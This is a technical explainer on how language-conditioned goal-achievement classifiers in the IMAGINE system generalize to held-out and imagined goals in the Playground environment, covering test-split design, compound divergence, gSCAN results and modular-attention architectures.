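# How goal-achievement classifiers trained on descriptions generalize to imagined goals

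## What the classifier judges, and why no one else can judge imagined goals

A goal-achievement classifier is a learned function that takes the state of an environment and a sentence naming a goal, and outputs whether the state satisfies the sentence. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent's policy, another learned function, chooses an action based on what the agent observes and its current goal. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a number that scores the outcome. A programmer usually writes the rule that computes the reward, but nobody can write a rule in advance for every goal that an agent might invent for itself. A classifier that takes any goal sentence as input can compute the reward instead, which is why papers in this field call it the reward function.

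The best-studied example is IMAGINE, a learning system that Colas, Karch and colleagues built and tested in a small simulated world (*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration*, 2020). Its agent receives no instructions and no reward from the environment. Each episode is a run of limited length in a fresh scene, and at the end a social partner describes in short sentences what the agent has achieved. The partner is a scripted function that loosely imitates a parent. The agent learns the classifier from these descriptions, then composes goal sentences that the partner has never uttered and practises those as well. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a later paper on agents that set their own goals ("autotelic" agents) and learn from people, calls the learned reward function the "technical cornerstone" of the work.

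### The Playground world

Colas and colleagues designed the Playground environment for these experiments. It is a continuous two-dimensional plane with coordinates from −1 to 1 on each axis. The agent is a hand that starts at the centre, moves in bounded steps and opens or closes a gripper. Every scene contains three objects out of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Each object is red, blue or green, but its exact shade, size and starting position vary, so the agent almost never sees the same scene twice.

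An empty hand can pick up an object if it is close enough to the object's centre when the gripper closes. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

The agent observes a list of numbers rather than images. The list describes each object with 39 numbers, which give its type (32 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0), position, colour, size and whether the hand is holding it. The rest of the list gives the hand's position and the gripper's state. The agent also receives the difference between the current observation and the one at the start of the episode, which lets it distinguish a lion that has grown from one that was already large.

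These numbers don't encode whether an object is an animal or a plant. A cactus and a rose have different type entries, which are no more alike than those of a cactus and a sofa. But the goal sentences use the category words, so the classifier has to learn from the descriptions alone which types count as plants.

A simple grammar generates all the sentences that describe something achievable:

| Predicate | What may follow it | Sentences |
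|---|---|---|
| go | one of nine zones, such as "center" or "bottom left" | 9 |
| grasp | a colour or "any", then one of the 32 types or one of five category words (living_thing, animal, plant, furniture, supply); or "any", a colour and "thing" | 151 |
| grow | a colour or "any", then one of the 20 animals and plants or one of three category words (living_thing, animal, plant); or "any", a colour and "thing" | 95 |

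The paper counts 256 achievable goals. The grammar as printed yields 255, a gap too small to affect any result.

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020) was accepted by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which published the paper's four reviews. Two reviewers considered the small set of goals a weakness, and one of them doubted whether the ideas would carry over to other tasks. Colas and colleagues kept the setup simple so they could study invented goals separately from the difficulties of vision and full natural language. The drawback is that much of the classifier's problem is already solved, since the scene comes divided into objects, each with the same clean set of features. A later package, flowersteam's *LittleZoo*, adds a text interface to Playground for agents built on language models.

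### One episode, from goal to update

Suppose the agent has taken "grasp red cat" as its goal. The partner makes the goal possible by placing a red cat in the scene, along with two other objects, say a green lion and some food. (*Language-Goal Imagination to Foster Creative Exploration in Deep RL* (Karch, Lair and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop version of the study, likens this to the way parents set up learning opportunities for infants.) The policy moves the hand for a fixed number of steps. The hand misses the cat, picks up the food and drops it on the lion, which grows.

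The partner now inspects the final state and says the sentences that are true of it. These include "You grow green lion", "You grow any lion", "You grow green animal", "You grow any animal" and "You grow any green thing". The agent removes "You" from each and adds the rest to its list of known goals. "Grow any living_thing" is also true, but the partner leaves it out because it is on the experimenters' list of held-out goals, which the partner may never mention.

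In the basic setting the partner's descriptions are always true, it is present in every episode, and it mentions every true sentence outside the held-out list. This last property lets the agent extract negative examples from silence. If a sentence is already on the list of known goals and the partner does not utter it, the agent concludes that it did not achieve that goal. One final state s therefore produces two kinds of training example for the classifier:

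- (s, g, 1) for every goal g that the partner has just described;
- (s, g, 0) for every known goal g that the partner has not described this time.

"Grasp red cat" belongs to the second group if the partner has described it before. "Grow any living_thing" belongs to neither group because the agent has never received it.

Training the classifier is then an ordinary binary classification problem. A language encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into 100 numbers, is trained along with it. The agent updates both once every 1,200 episodes. It updates the policy much more often, on single steps drawn from its memory of past episodes, using hindsight replay. This technique takes steps recorded while the agent pursued one goal and treats them as if it had been pursuing another, so the failed attempt on the cat can become practice for "grow green lion". To choose the substitute goal, the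 agent runs the classifier on about 40 candidate sentences and favours those that the recorded state satisfies. The classifier also supplies the reward. The partner's descriptions therefore train the policy only indirectly, through the classifier, which the agent applies to states from the middle of an episode as well as from its end.

The list of known goals starts empty, and the agent conditions its policy on random numbers until the partner describes something. Once the experimenters switch on imagination, the agent draws half of its goals from the known list and half from a list of imagined goals, which it produces by swapping words between known sentences.

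One reviewer questioned this arrangement and asked for real problems in which a person can label what an agent has done but cannot tell it whether it reached its goal. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* defends the choice by pointing to child development, where descriptions are a large part of how parents teach language. The episode above suggests a more practical reason. If told only that it had failed to grasp the cat, the agent would have gained one negative example, whereas the descriptions gave it at least five positive examples for goals it was not attempting. But this advantage is only a saving in labeling effort, and someone willing to answer yes or no for every goal the agent pursued could judge imagined goals too. The reviewer's question therefore has some force, because the absence of an outside judge partly results from how the experimenters set up the problem.

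### Systematic generalization

Playground generates a new scene every time, so the classifier must apply even familiar sentences to new object positions, shades and surrounding objects. Success at this doesn't show that it can apply an unfamiliar sentence, which imagined goals require.

Systematic generalization is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a classifier trained on "grow any animal" and "grasp any plant" should also handle "grow any plant". It can learn which object types count as plants from sentences about grasping them, and that "grow" means an increase in size over the episode from sentences about growing animals. If it has learned these separately, it can recognize a plant that has grown, even though no description combined the two words. If it has instead tied "grow" to the type entries of the animals in its training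 examples, it will fail on the new sentence. Both solutions fit the described goals equally well, so distinguishing them requires a test on undescribed goals.

Karch and colleagues add that systematic generalization can occur only when objects share attributes. For example, size means the same thing for a lion as for a cactus and appears in the same place in each object's description, so what the classifier learns about the size of one can apply to the other.

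The study's main example is growing plants, and Karch and colleagues write that their agents "are never told they could grow plants". The printed lists make this doubtful. The held-out list contains every "grow" sentence that names a plant or uses the words "plant" or "living_thing", but it does not contain "grow any red thing" or the blue and green versions. A partner that followed the lists exactly would say "You grow any red thing" when a red cactus had just grown. The classifier may well have had labelled examples of growing plants, then, under sentences that do not name them. It would still have to combine "grow" with "plant" on its own, but its training data would already include plants growing.

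Colas and colleagues call the held-out sentences "out-of-distribution" goals. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the label depends on which distribution is meant, since a new combination of old words may be in-distribution for a good language model. The objection is fair, and "held-out" avoids the problem by describing only what the experimenters did.

### Goals without an outside judge

When an agent tries to achieve a goal it has composed itself, such as "grow red tree", the environment gives no reward. The partner may arrange a scene with a red tree in it, but it will not say "grow red tree" at the end of the episode, whether or not the tree has grown, because the sentence is on the held-out list. The agent would therefore be wrong to treat silence as failure, as it does for known goals. IMAGINE does not apply that rule to imagined goals. It keeps them on a separate list and creates no positive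 or negative training examples for the classifier from them.

The experimenters can compute whether the tree has grown, and they do so when they test the agent, but they do not give the agent the result. During training, the only signal of whether the agent has achieved "grow red tree" is the output of a classifier trained without any labelled examples of that goal.

Many imagined goals are also impossible. "Grow blue door" is a well-formed sentence, but a classifier that has learned what "grow" means should reject every state for it. "Go right left" is incoherent. One reviewer asked how the partner sets the scene for an impossible goal. The rule still makes sense for the door, since the partner can supply a blue one, but "go right left" involves no object to supply. The agent has no separate test to distinguish impossible goals from difficult ones. For later work, Colas and colleagues suggest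 training several classifiers and keeping only the imagined goals on which they agree.

If the classifier outputs "reached" when the tree has not grown, training reinforces whatever the agent was doing, and no later description will directly contradict that output. If the classifier never outputs "reached", the policy gets no reward to learn from. New descriptions of other goals can still change the classifier's outputs for "grow red tree", because the sentences share words and the network shares its parameters, but the change may not make those outputs more accurate. Colas and colleagues conclude that agents whose classifiers generalize poorly cannot evaluate their performance on imagined goals, and so cannot improve on them.

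This limits what the agent can learn by practising an imagined goal, but the policy may still achieve an unfamiliar goal on its first attempt without help from the classifier.

### Classifier transfer, policy transfer and practice

Colas and colleagues accordingly distinguish several ways in which the agent can generalize, and each calls for its own measurement.

To test whether the classifier transfers, the experimenters give it recorded states and a held-out sentence, then compare its outputs with the correct answers. The agent does not need to act for this test.

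To test whether the policy transfers, the experimenters give it a held-out sentence it has not practiced and count how often it succeeds. The paper calls this zero-shot generalization of the policy. The classifier plays no part in the count, but the result is not wholly independent of it, because the policy receives the sentence through the language encoder trained alongside the classifier.

To test whether training on imagined goals improves the policy, the experimenters have the agent practise with the classifier's outputs as reward and check whether its success on held-out goals rises. The paper's term for this is n-shot generalization, meaning that the agent has attempted the goal many times, though the partner has never mentioned it.

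The policy and the classifier can generalize differently to the same goal, as they do for growing plants. Before practising these goals, the policy treated plants like animals and brought them food or water with equal probability when both were available. This was a sensible extension of what it had learned, but it was wrong half the time. The classifier's task was easier because it only had to detect that a plant had grown, which in Playground happens only after watering. It did not need to represent the fact that plants require water. Once the agent began to practise these goals, it was rewarded only when it brought water, and the policy shifted towards doing so.

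One NeurIPS reviewer suggested that imagination helps in general because a reward model that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that generalizes, so the reward model can be used to train the policy. This explanation is convincing for goals like this one, because recognizing the result takes less knowledge than producing it. It may not hold where the result is hard to recognize.

A classifier that transfers to imagined goals is also not enough by itself to make practicing them useful. Karch and colleagues combined IMAGINE's classifier with a simpler policy network, which takes the whole scene as a single long vector, and found no significant benefit from practice on imagined goals. An experimenter who measured only the policy's success could have blamed the classifier for that failure.

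## Choosing which goals to withhold

The choice of held-out goals determines what a test of the classifier measures. If the partner never says "grasp red tree", a good score on that goal shows that the classifier can combine a known colour with a known object, but not that it can recognize a plant that has grown.

Colas and colleagues hold out 64 of Playground's achievable goals, in five categories:

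| Category | Held-out goals | Number | Related goals that the partner still describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colour with object | "grasp blue door", "grasp green dog", "grasp red tree", "grow green dog" | 4 | "grasp green tree", "grasp red cat", "grasp any tree" |
| 2. Unknown object word | "grasp" or "grow" with "flower" | 8 | "grasp any plant", "grasp any rose" |
| 3. Predicate with category | "grasp" with "animal" | 4 | "grow any animal", "grasp any cat" |
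| 4. Predicate with object | "grasp" with "fly" | 4 | "grow any fly", "grasp any cat" |
| 5. Predicate with other dynamics | "grow" with nine plant names, "plant" or "living_thing" | 44 | "grow any animal", "grasp any cactus" |

In every category except the first, each phrase comes in four versions, with "any", "blue", "green" and "red". The partner avoids all 64 goals in the same training run, so withholding goals from one category can affect another.

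### What a correct verdict requires

To classify "grasp red tree", the classifier has to combine what it learned about "red" from other objects with what it learned about "tree" from trees of other colours. This is a mild test because the classifier still gets labelled examples of held red trees under other sentences. When the hand holds a red tree, the partner still says "grasp any tree" and "grasp any red thing". Since the hand holds only one object at a time, those two sentences are both true exactly when "grasp red tree" is true. Each colour also still occurs with 30 of the 32 object types.

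The agent never hears the word "flower", although flowers appear in its scenes and the partner describes a held flower as a plant. For "grasp any flower", Colas and colleagues suggest reasoning by elimination, since every other object type has a name and the unfamiliar word must belong to the type without one. No training example rewards this reasoning, and the new word can disturb the encoding of the whole sentence. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a companion study with the same 64 goals, instead treats the category as extending a colour to an unknown object. That fits "grasp red flower" but not "grasp any flower", which names no colour. The category has little bearing on imagined goals, because IMAGINE composes them from words it already knows.

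The word "animal" occurs in training only after "grow", so to recognize "grasp any animal" the classifier must learn which object types are animals from sentences about growing, then apply that knowledge to grasping. If no plant ever grew during training, "grow any animal" would be true whenever anything had grown, and the classifier could fit all its examples without learning what an animal is. Only episodes in which a plant grows, often by accident, provide evidence that "animal" excludes plants, because the partner does not say "grow any animal" and the agent records a negative example.

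"Grasp any fly" requires a similar generalization for a single object type. The classifier can learn "fly" from sentences about growing flies and "grasp" from sentences about other objects. This should be easier because other animals often grow, and each such episode is a negative example for "grow any fly".

The plant goals reverse the direction of transfer. The classifier is trained on descriptions that pair plant names with "grasp" and has to apply those names to "grow". Colas and colleagues say this is harder than the "fly" goals because plants grow only with water and because the goals mix object names with category words. The need for water matters mainly for the policy. The classifier's difficulty is that the partner has used "grow" almost entirely about animals. Four of the 44 goals contain "living_thing" and are also true when an animal grows, so a classifier that recognizes only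 animal growth could still judge those four correctly in some cases.

### How the mix of goals affects the average

The counts in the table above come from Colas and colleagues' printed list of goals. Their text instead gives four goals for "flower" and 48 for growing plants. Both versions total 64, because the text counts the four "grow flower" goals among the plants. The difference matters for interpreting failures. A classifier that misjudges "grow any flower" may not have learned the word "flower", or it may not apply "grow" to plants, and this goal alone can't show which. "Grow red tree", which the list puts among the plant goals, has the same problem, because the partner never uses "tree" with either "red" or "grow".

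The 44 plant goals make up 69% of the test set, so an average over all 64 goals mostly measures performance on growing plants. A classifier that is perfect on the colour, "animal" and "fly" goals but fails on all the others would average 19%, while one that is perfect only on the plant goals would average 69%. Averaging the five category scores instead reverses the order, giving the first classifier 60% and the second 20%. Colas and colleagues also plot the scores for each category, which avoids this problem.

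In one experiment in the companion study, Karch and colleagues tested a related classifier on eleven held-out grasping goals, none of which were "flower" or "grow" goals. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.94, while IMAGINE's classifier scored 0.64 on all 64 goals. The mix of test goals may explain part of the gap, but the two classifiers also differed in design and training goals.

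The "animal" and "fly" categories have a different weakness, because each consists of four versions of one phrase. If the classifier has learned the wrong meaning of "fly", all four goals are likely to fail together. Colas and colleagues repeat their experiments with ten random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between training runs but not whether "grasp any pig" or "grasp any cow" would have worked as well.

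### Atom and compound divergence

Colas and colleagues claim that their held-out goals have "null atom divergence" from the described goals, meaning that the sentences are new but every word in them also occurs in training. The term comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a way to measure how well a split into training and test data tests new combinations. In this method, atoms are the basic parts of an example and compounds are combinations of those parts. A good split keeps the frequencies of atoms as similar as possible in training and test, and makes the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

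Both measures use the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two frequency distributions. If p_k is the share of item k in training and q_k is its share in the test, then

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no items. The divergence is 1 − C_α, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The lower α for compounds makes the divergence depend more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

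Take a training set with equal numbers of "grow any animal" and "grasp any plant", and a test set with equal numbers of "grow any plant" and "grasp any animal". Every word has the same share in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. If the compounds are the pairings of predicate and noun, the sets have none in common, and the compound divergence is 1. Now suppose that "grow any plant" makes up 1% of the training sentences. The compound divergence falls to 1 − 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.66. Even a rare leak therefore lowers it considerably. (The full method also weights compounds, to avoid counting a small combination again when it nearly always occurs inside a larger one.)

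Keysers and colleagues tested three neural networks on a dataset of questions about films, people and companies. All three exceeded 97% accuracy on a random split. On splits with maximum compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02, their average accuracy was 15% to 19%. Compound divergence predicted accuracy much better than differences in sentence length did (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22).

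IMAGINE's split does not meet the standard of null atom divergence. "Flower" occurs in eight held-out goals and in no described goal. Every other test word occurs in training, but in different proportions. "Grow" begins 49 of the 64 held-out sentences (77%) but only 46 of the 191 described sentences that the printed grammar yields (24%). With words as atoms and each sentence counted once, the atom divergence is about 0.22, roughly eleven times Keysers and colleagues' limit. Removing the "flower" goals barely changes it. The figure for an actual training run would depend on how often the agent hears each sentence. Still, a low score on this test could partly reflect limited practice with "grow" rather than difficulty with new combinations.

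### Comparison with gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, which has a separate test set for each kind of withheld combination. gSCAN adds a grid of coloured shapes to SCAN, an earlier dataset that pairs text commands with action sequences. An agent receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and is marked correct only if its whole sequence of actions matches the target.

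The table shows the accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, of Ruis and colleagues' baseline network and of a later network from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021).

| Split | Withheld from training | Still in training | Baseline, 2020 | Later network, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Random | no particular combination | the same commands in other grids | 98 | 100 |
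| B. Yellow squares | commands that name both the colour and shape of a yellow square | yellow squares as targets, under names such as "the square" | 55 | 100 |
| C. Red squares | red squares as targets | red squares in the background, other red targets, other squares | 24 | 99 |
| D. Direction | targets to the south-west | targets in all other directions | 0 | 0 |
| E. Relative size | circles of size 2 under the name "small" | the same circles under other names, such as "big" | 35 | 99 |
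| F. Verb with object class | "push" with squares of size 3 | "pull" with these squares, "push" with other shapes of size 3 | 93 | 100 |
| G. New adverb | all but one example of "cautiously" | one example | 0 | 0 |
| H. Adverb with verb | "pull" with "while spinning" | each of them in other commands | 23 | 22 |
| I. Length | sequences of more than 15 actions | shorter sequences | 2 | not tested |

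IMAGINE's colour goals resemble the yellow-square split, because the partner still describes the agent grasping a red tree, but with different words. To match the red-square split, the partner would have to stay silent whenever this happened. The baseline did worse on red squares, but its yellow-square result had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points over three runs, so the averages don't show which test is harder.

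The gSCAN split closest to the "fly" goals withholds "push" for squares of size 3. These squares are heavy, so the agent has to push twice to move one a single cell. It can infer this from pulling the same squares, which also takes two actions per cell. No split corresponds to the plant goals, where a familiar action, bringing food, does not work on a new class of objects. No split uses a completely unknown word either.

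Qiu and colleagues' network is a general-purpose transformer in which the command and the grid each influence how the network processes the other. It nearly solved four of the systematic splits and failed on the direction and adverb splits. On the two adverb splits, the agent still finished in the correct position in 98% and 88% of cases, so it usually found the right object but moved there in the wrong way. These are failures to produce the right actions, so they are better evidence about policies than about classifiers. Ruis and Lake later built a system from separately trained modules. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that this system did well on both adverb splits, but only slightly better than the baseline, or about the same, on the others.

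Success on one split does not predict success on another. Qiu and colleagues added splits with spatial relations, such as "a blue square next to a red circle", and tested their network with and without attention between the command and the grid. Removing the attention raised accuracy from 59% to 86% on targets north of a second object, but lowered it from 50% to 11% when yellow squares were the targets. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compares how systems rank on different splits. Of the four splits of NACS, a variant of SCAN, only the length split gave rankings close to those from any of SCAN's splits, probably because many models fail on all of these splits.

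### Designing a split

The following procedure would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Write out the grammar and list the pairings of interest, such as colour with object or predicate with category. Hold out goals that contain only one new pairing. Put goals with two, such as "grow red tree", in a separate group.
2. Check that every word in the held-out goals also occurs in described goals, in several contexts and in a similar proportion. Test unknown words separately.
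3. Look for other sentences that describe the same event, such as "grow any red thing" for a red cactus. These are acceptable if the test concerns new sentences. If it concerns new events, the partner has to stay silent about those events altogether.
4. Hold out several words of each kind and change them between runs, for example "fly" in one and "pig" in another. Hand-picked splits show which pairing caused a failure, whereas maximum-divergence splits cover many pairings at once. Researchers still use both: *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) works with hand-picked SCAN splits, and *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) with maximum-divergence ones.
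5. Include test states that a classifier could easily get wrong. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) converts Keysers and colleagues' dataset into a yes-or-no task and takes plausible wrong answers from trained models, because the task would otherwise be too easy. For "grow any plant", useful negatives include an animal that has grown beside an unchanged plant, and a plant that the hand holds but that has not grown.
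6. Work out what a simple shortcut would score. On gSCAN's relative-size split, the baseline reached 53% when the command also named a colour, about what it would get by guessing between the two circles of that colour.
7. Choose the network's settings using described goals only. Keysers and colleagues warn that tuning on data with the same distribution as the test leaks information about it.
8. Report the score and the number of goals for each category.

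A failure would then point to a different fault in each category:

- **Colour with object:** The classifier has probably memorized particular pairs instead of learning colour and object type separately. This is the mildest of the tests, so a failure here would cast doubt on good results elsewhere.
- **Unknown object word:** The classifier cannot work out a word's meaning by elimination. This reveals little about how it combines words it knows.
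- **Predicate with category:** The classifier has either not learned which types are animals or not carried that knowledge over to grasping. Testing "grow any animal" on scenes where only a plant has grown would help to distinguish these. If the classifier accepts them, it has not learned the category.
- **Predicate with object:** The classifier has tied "grasp" to the objects it has heard the word used with, or tied "fly" to growth.
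- **Predicate with other dynamics:** The classifier has tied "grow" to animals. If its verdicts are correct and the agent still fails to grow plants, the fault lies with the policy.

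## Building a classifier that judges one object at a time

A classifier can use what it learns from a held cat to recognize a held tree only if it processes the two objects in the same way. IMAGINE's classifier does this by applying the same network to each object separately. It accepts the scene if at least one object satisfies the goal sentence. Colas and colleagues call this design a modular-attention architecture and compare it with a flat network, which takes the features of all the objects as one long vector.

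### From sentence to verdict

The network goes through five steps:

1. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, reads the goal sentence. Each word enters as a code containing a single 1, so "red" starts out no closer to "green" than to "grow". The memory after the last word is a list of 100 numbers.
2. A single layer of weights turns these 100 numbers into a gate. A sigmoid function keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1.
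3. The gate multiplies the features of each object, entry by entry. These include the features of the hand, and how much everything has changed since the episode began.
4. A shared network turns each object's gated features into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that this object satisfies the goal.
5. A small network combines the scores. The experimenters train it beforehand to imitate a logical OR, so it outputs "reached" whenever the highest score is above 0.5.

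In symbols, let s_i be the features of object i, α_g the gate for goal g, f the shared scoring network and ⊙ entry-by-entry multiplication. For three objects, the verdict is

R(s, g) = OR[ f(s_1 ⊙ α_g), f(s_2 ⊙ α_g), f(s_3 ⊙ α_g) ]

From the features that Karch and colleagues list, s_i has 84 numbers per object. The hand contributes 3 and the object 39, of which 32 give its type and 3 its colour. The change in each of these 42 numbers since the start of the episode adds another 42. The gate therefore has 84 entries too. Type and colour never change during an episode, so the 35 numbers that record their changes are always 0.

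The partner's descriptions don't indicate which object made a sentence true, but the OR lets the classifier learn from them. If the label is "not reached", training lowers the scores of all three objects. If it is "reached", one high score is enough, and over many scenes, only high scores for objects that satisfy the sentence will fit all the labels. Karch and colleagues use a trained network for the OR because corrections have to pass back through it to the scoring network and the language encoder.

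Goals such as "go top" don't involve an object. They still fit the design because every object's input contains the hand's position, so the classifier can produce the same output for all three objects.

### What the gate lets through

Colas and colleagues plotted the gates from one training run. The gate passes the hand's vertical position for "go top" and the change in the object's size for "grow" goals.

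When a sentence names an object type, the gate suppresses the entry for that type and passes the entries for the others. If the sentence names a tree and the object is a tree, the gate multiplies the single 1 in the object's type entries by almost 0. If the object is a cat, the 1 remains. A value near zero therefore indicates a match. Category words suppress several entries in the same way, so "plant" should suppress all ten plant types.

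This arrangement simplifies the scoring network's task because the network only has to check whether anything remains in the type entries, and the check is the same whether the sentence named "tree", "cactus" or "plant". A gate that passed the named type and suppressed the rest would have the same advantage, so the choice between the two probably doesn't matter.

### "Grasp red tree" in a scene of three objects

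Suppose the scene contains a red tree, a green tree and a red cat. Suppose also that the gate works the same way for colours as for types, suppressing the red value and passing the green and blue values. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the gate for "grasp red tree" is 0.02 for the tree entry, 0.95 for every other type, 0.05 for red, 0.90 for green and blue, and 0.98 for the entry recording whether the hand is holding the object. The gate is close to 0 for all other entries. The red tree's colour is 0.90 red, 0.10 green and 0.15 blue, so its green and blue values add up to 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.15), or about 0.23, after gating. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

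| Object | Remaining type value | Remaining green and blue | Score if the hand holds the red tree | Score if the hand holds the red cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tree | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Green tree | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Red cat | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

When the hand holds the red tree, the tree has almost nothing left in its type entries, little green or blue, and a holding value of 0.98. Its score of 0.96 is above 0.5, so the classifier outputs "reached". When the hand holds the cat instead, the scene still contains something red, a tree and a held object, but no single object is all three. The highest score is 0.06, so the classifier outputs "not reached". A classifier that checked for the three properties anywhere in the scene would wrongly output "reached" here.

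"Grasp red tree" is a held-out goal, so the network never trains on its gate. If the sentence still produces the gate described above, the scoring network can apply the same check it already uses for "grasp red cat" and "grasp green tree". Transfer then depends on whether the sentence produces the right gate, which the architecture doesn't ensure. The LSTM compresses the whole sentence before the gate is computed, and it could encode "red" differently before "tree" than before "cat".

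Colas and colleagues also projected the sentence encodings from one run onto two dimensions. The encodings grouped mainly by predicate and then by colour, with no clear grouping by object type or category. This is weak evidence about how words combine, because projecting from 100 dimensions to two loses most of the information. The gates show that the encodings carry the object type, even though the projection does not make it visible.

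### Comparison with a flat network

Colas and colleagues compared the architectures on 50,000 recorded trajectories with their descriptions, without training a policy at the same time. They trained both networks on the final states of episodes and tested them on states from any point in other episodes. The F1 score is high only if most of a classifier's "reached" classifications are right and it finds most of the cases where the goal was reached.

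| Network | F1 on described goals | F1 on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Modular-attention | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The modular network is clearly better in both columns. But the flat network's main problem is with the described goals, where it reaches only 0.60 in new scenes. From described to held-out goals, the modular network loses 0.34 and the flat network loses 0.38, though the modular network keeps 65% of its score and the flat network keeps 37%. So judging objects separately helps a great deal with learning the described goals, but it's less clear how much it helps with transfer. A fairer test of transfer would give the flat network more data, or make it larger, until it matched the modular one on described goals.

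The flat network learns slowly because it has to learn what "grasp any tree" means three times, once for each object position. Its input, if it contains the hand's features once, has 240 numbers: 3 for the hand, 39 for each of three objects, and the changes in all of them. A held tree involves different entries depending on its position in that input. The modular network learns what the goal means once, from all three positions.

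Karch and colleagues collected the trajectories with an agent they had trained using modular-attention networks. They first tried an agent that acted at random, but it rarely achieved some of the goals, and a classifier trained on its data performed poorly. The scores in the table therefore come from data collected by a fairly competent agent, which IMAGINE does not have at the start of training. Colas and colleagues judged the flat classifier too weak to train a policy and used the modular one in all their other experiments, including a comparison of modular and flat policies.

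Replacing the modular network with the flat one removes three features at the same time: the shared scoring network, the gate applied to each object, and the OR. Colas and colleagues did not remove them one at a time, so the scores can't show which of them matters. Three further networks would help to separate them:

- one with different weights for each object position, but with the gate and the OR;
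- one that appends the sentence encoding to each object's features instead of using a gate;
- one that adds up the objects' outputs and learns a verdict from the total, without an OR.

A second flat network has no gate and appends the sentence encoding to the features of the scene. Karch and colleagues found that the modular classifier was significantly better than both flat versions. Colas and colleagues report that the two flat versions did not differ significantly in preliminary experiments, and they kept the gate because it makes the network easier to interpret. A gate over the whole scene therefore seems to contribute little. A gate over single objects might contribute more, because the same check can then work for every object word.

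### Scenes with more than three objects

A flat network has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't process a fourth object. The modular network can apply its scoring network to any number of objects. How a fourth object affects the final classification depends on how the modular network combines the scores.

Karch and colleagues note that the OR is equivalent to taking the maximum. If the red tree scores 0.96 and seven more objects each score 0.02, the maximum is still 0.96, so extra objects should not affect the classifier, "given a perfect OR". But the scoring network must also be accurate, because one wrongly accepted object makes the whole scene count as a success. If each irrelevant object independently had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, three such objects would cause a false "reached" in about 3% of scenes, and ten in almost 10%.

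The policy also processes each object with a shared network, but it adds up the results and passes the total to a final network that chooses the action. An OR would not work here because the policy needs the locations of both the plant and the water to grow the plant. However, every additional object changes the sum, even an irrelevant one, so a final network trained on three objects can receive totals unlike any it received before.

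Karch and colleagues trained a policy in scenes with three objects and tested it in scenes with up to ten. It still did reasonably well on described goals, but its success on held-out goals fell quickly as the number of objects rose. They suggest varying the number of objects during training. They tested only the policy, so the argument about the maximum is the only support for the classifier's robustness.

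The OR also limits the classifier to goals of the form "some object is red, a tree and held". All of Playground's object goals fit this form. The classifier could not judge "grow every plant" or "grow two plants", because one object's success is not enough. Goals that relate two objects need a network that takes both as input together.

### How much the features supply in advance

The input separates the objects and their properties, and it also contains numbers that almost define the two main predicates. "Grasp" corresponds to the entry for whether the hand holds the object, and "grow" to the change in size. Judging "grasp red tree" requires only five of the 84 numbers: the tree entry, the three colour values and the holding entry.

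A gate suits such an input because it can switch off one property without affecting the others. If a single number mixed colour with type, scaling it would affect both. Karch and colleagues acknowledge that engineers currently have to encode these features, and suggest combining the architecture with methods that learn to represent objects from images. One NeurIPS reviewer of IMAGINE asked for tests that varied the object representations. A simple version would multiply each object's 39 numbers by a fixed random invertible matrix. This would keep all the information but mix the properties together, so any drop in the held-out score would indicate how much the network relies on their separation.

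The features don't account for the whole result, because the flat network received the same clean numbers and scored only 0.60 on described goals. The modular network also has to learn what each word refers to, including categories that appear nowhere in the input, and to keep a word's effect on the gate stable when the words around it change. The held-out score of 0.64 therefore mostly measures how well the classifier handles new combinations of words. It doesn't show that the classifier could discover colour, type or size for itself.

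### AGILE, a reward model that works from pixels

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked Colas and colleagues to compare their network with architectures "shown to help systematic generalization", citing "Bahdanau et al, 2018". That citation could refer to either of two papers, both relevant to IMAGINE's design. One introduces AGILE, which learns a reward model for instructions, and the other examines how the parts of a modular network should connect. The reviewer's wording fits the second better. The published paper compares the modular network only with flat ones.

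*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE. Its agent moves coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid, following instructions such as "put a red circle north of a blue square". The reward model receives the grid as a 56-by-56-pixel image, with no list of objects.

Bahdanau and colleagues train their reward model on positive examples from a fixed set of instructions, paired with images in which they are fulfilled. The negative examples are states the agent reaches while following an instruction. As the agent improves, more of these states are really successes, and treating them as failures damages the reward model. They therefore discard the negative examples that the model rates as most likely to be successes. Discarding 75% of the negative examples worked best. IMAGINE avoids this problem in its basic setting because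 the partner mentions every described goal the agent has achieved.

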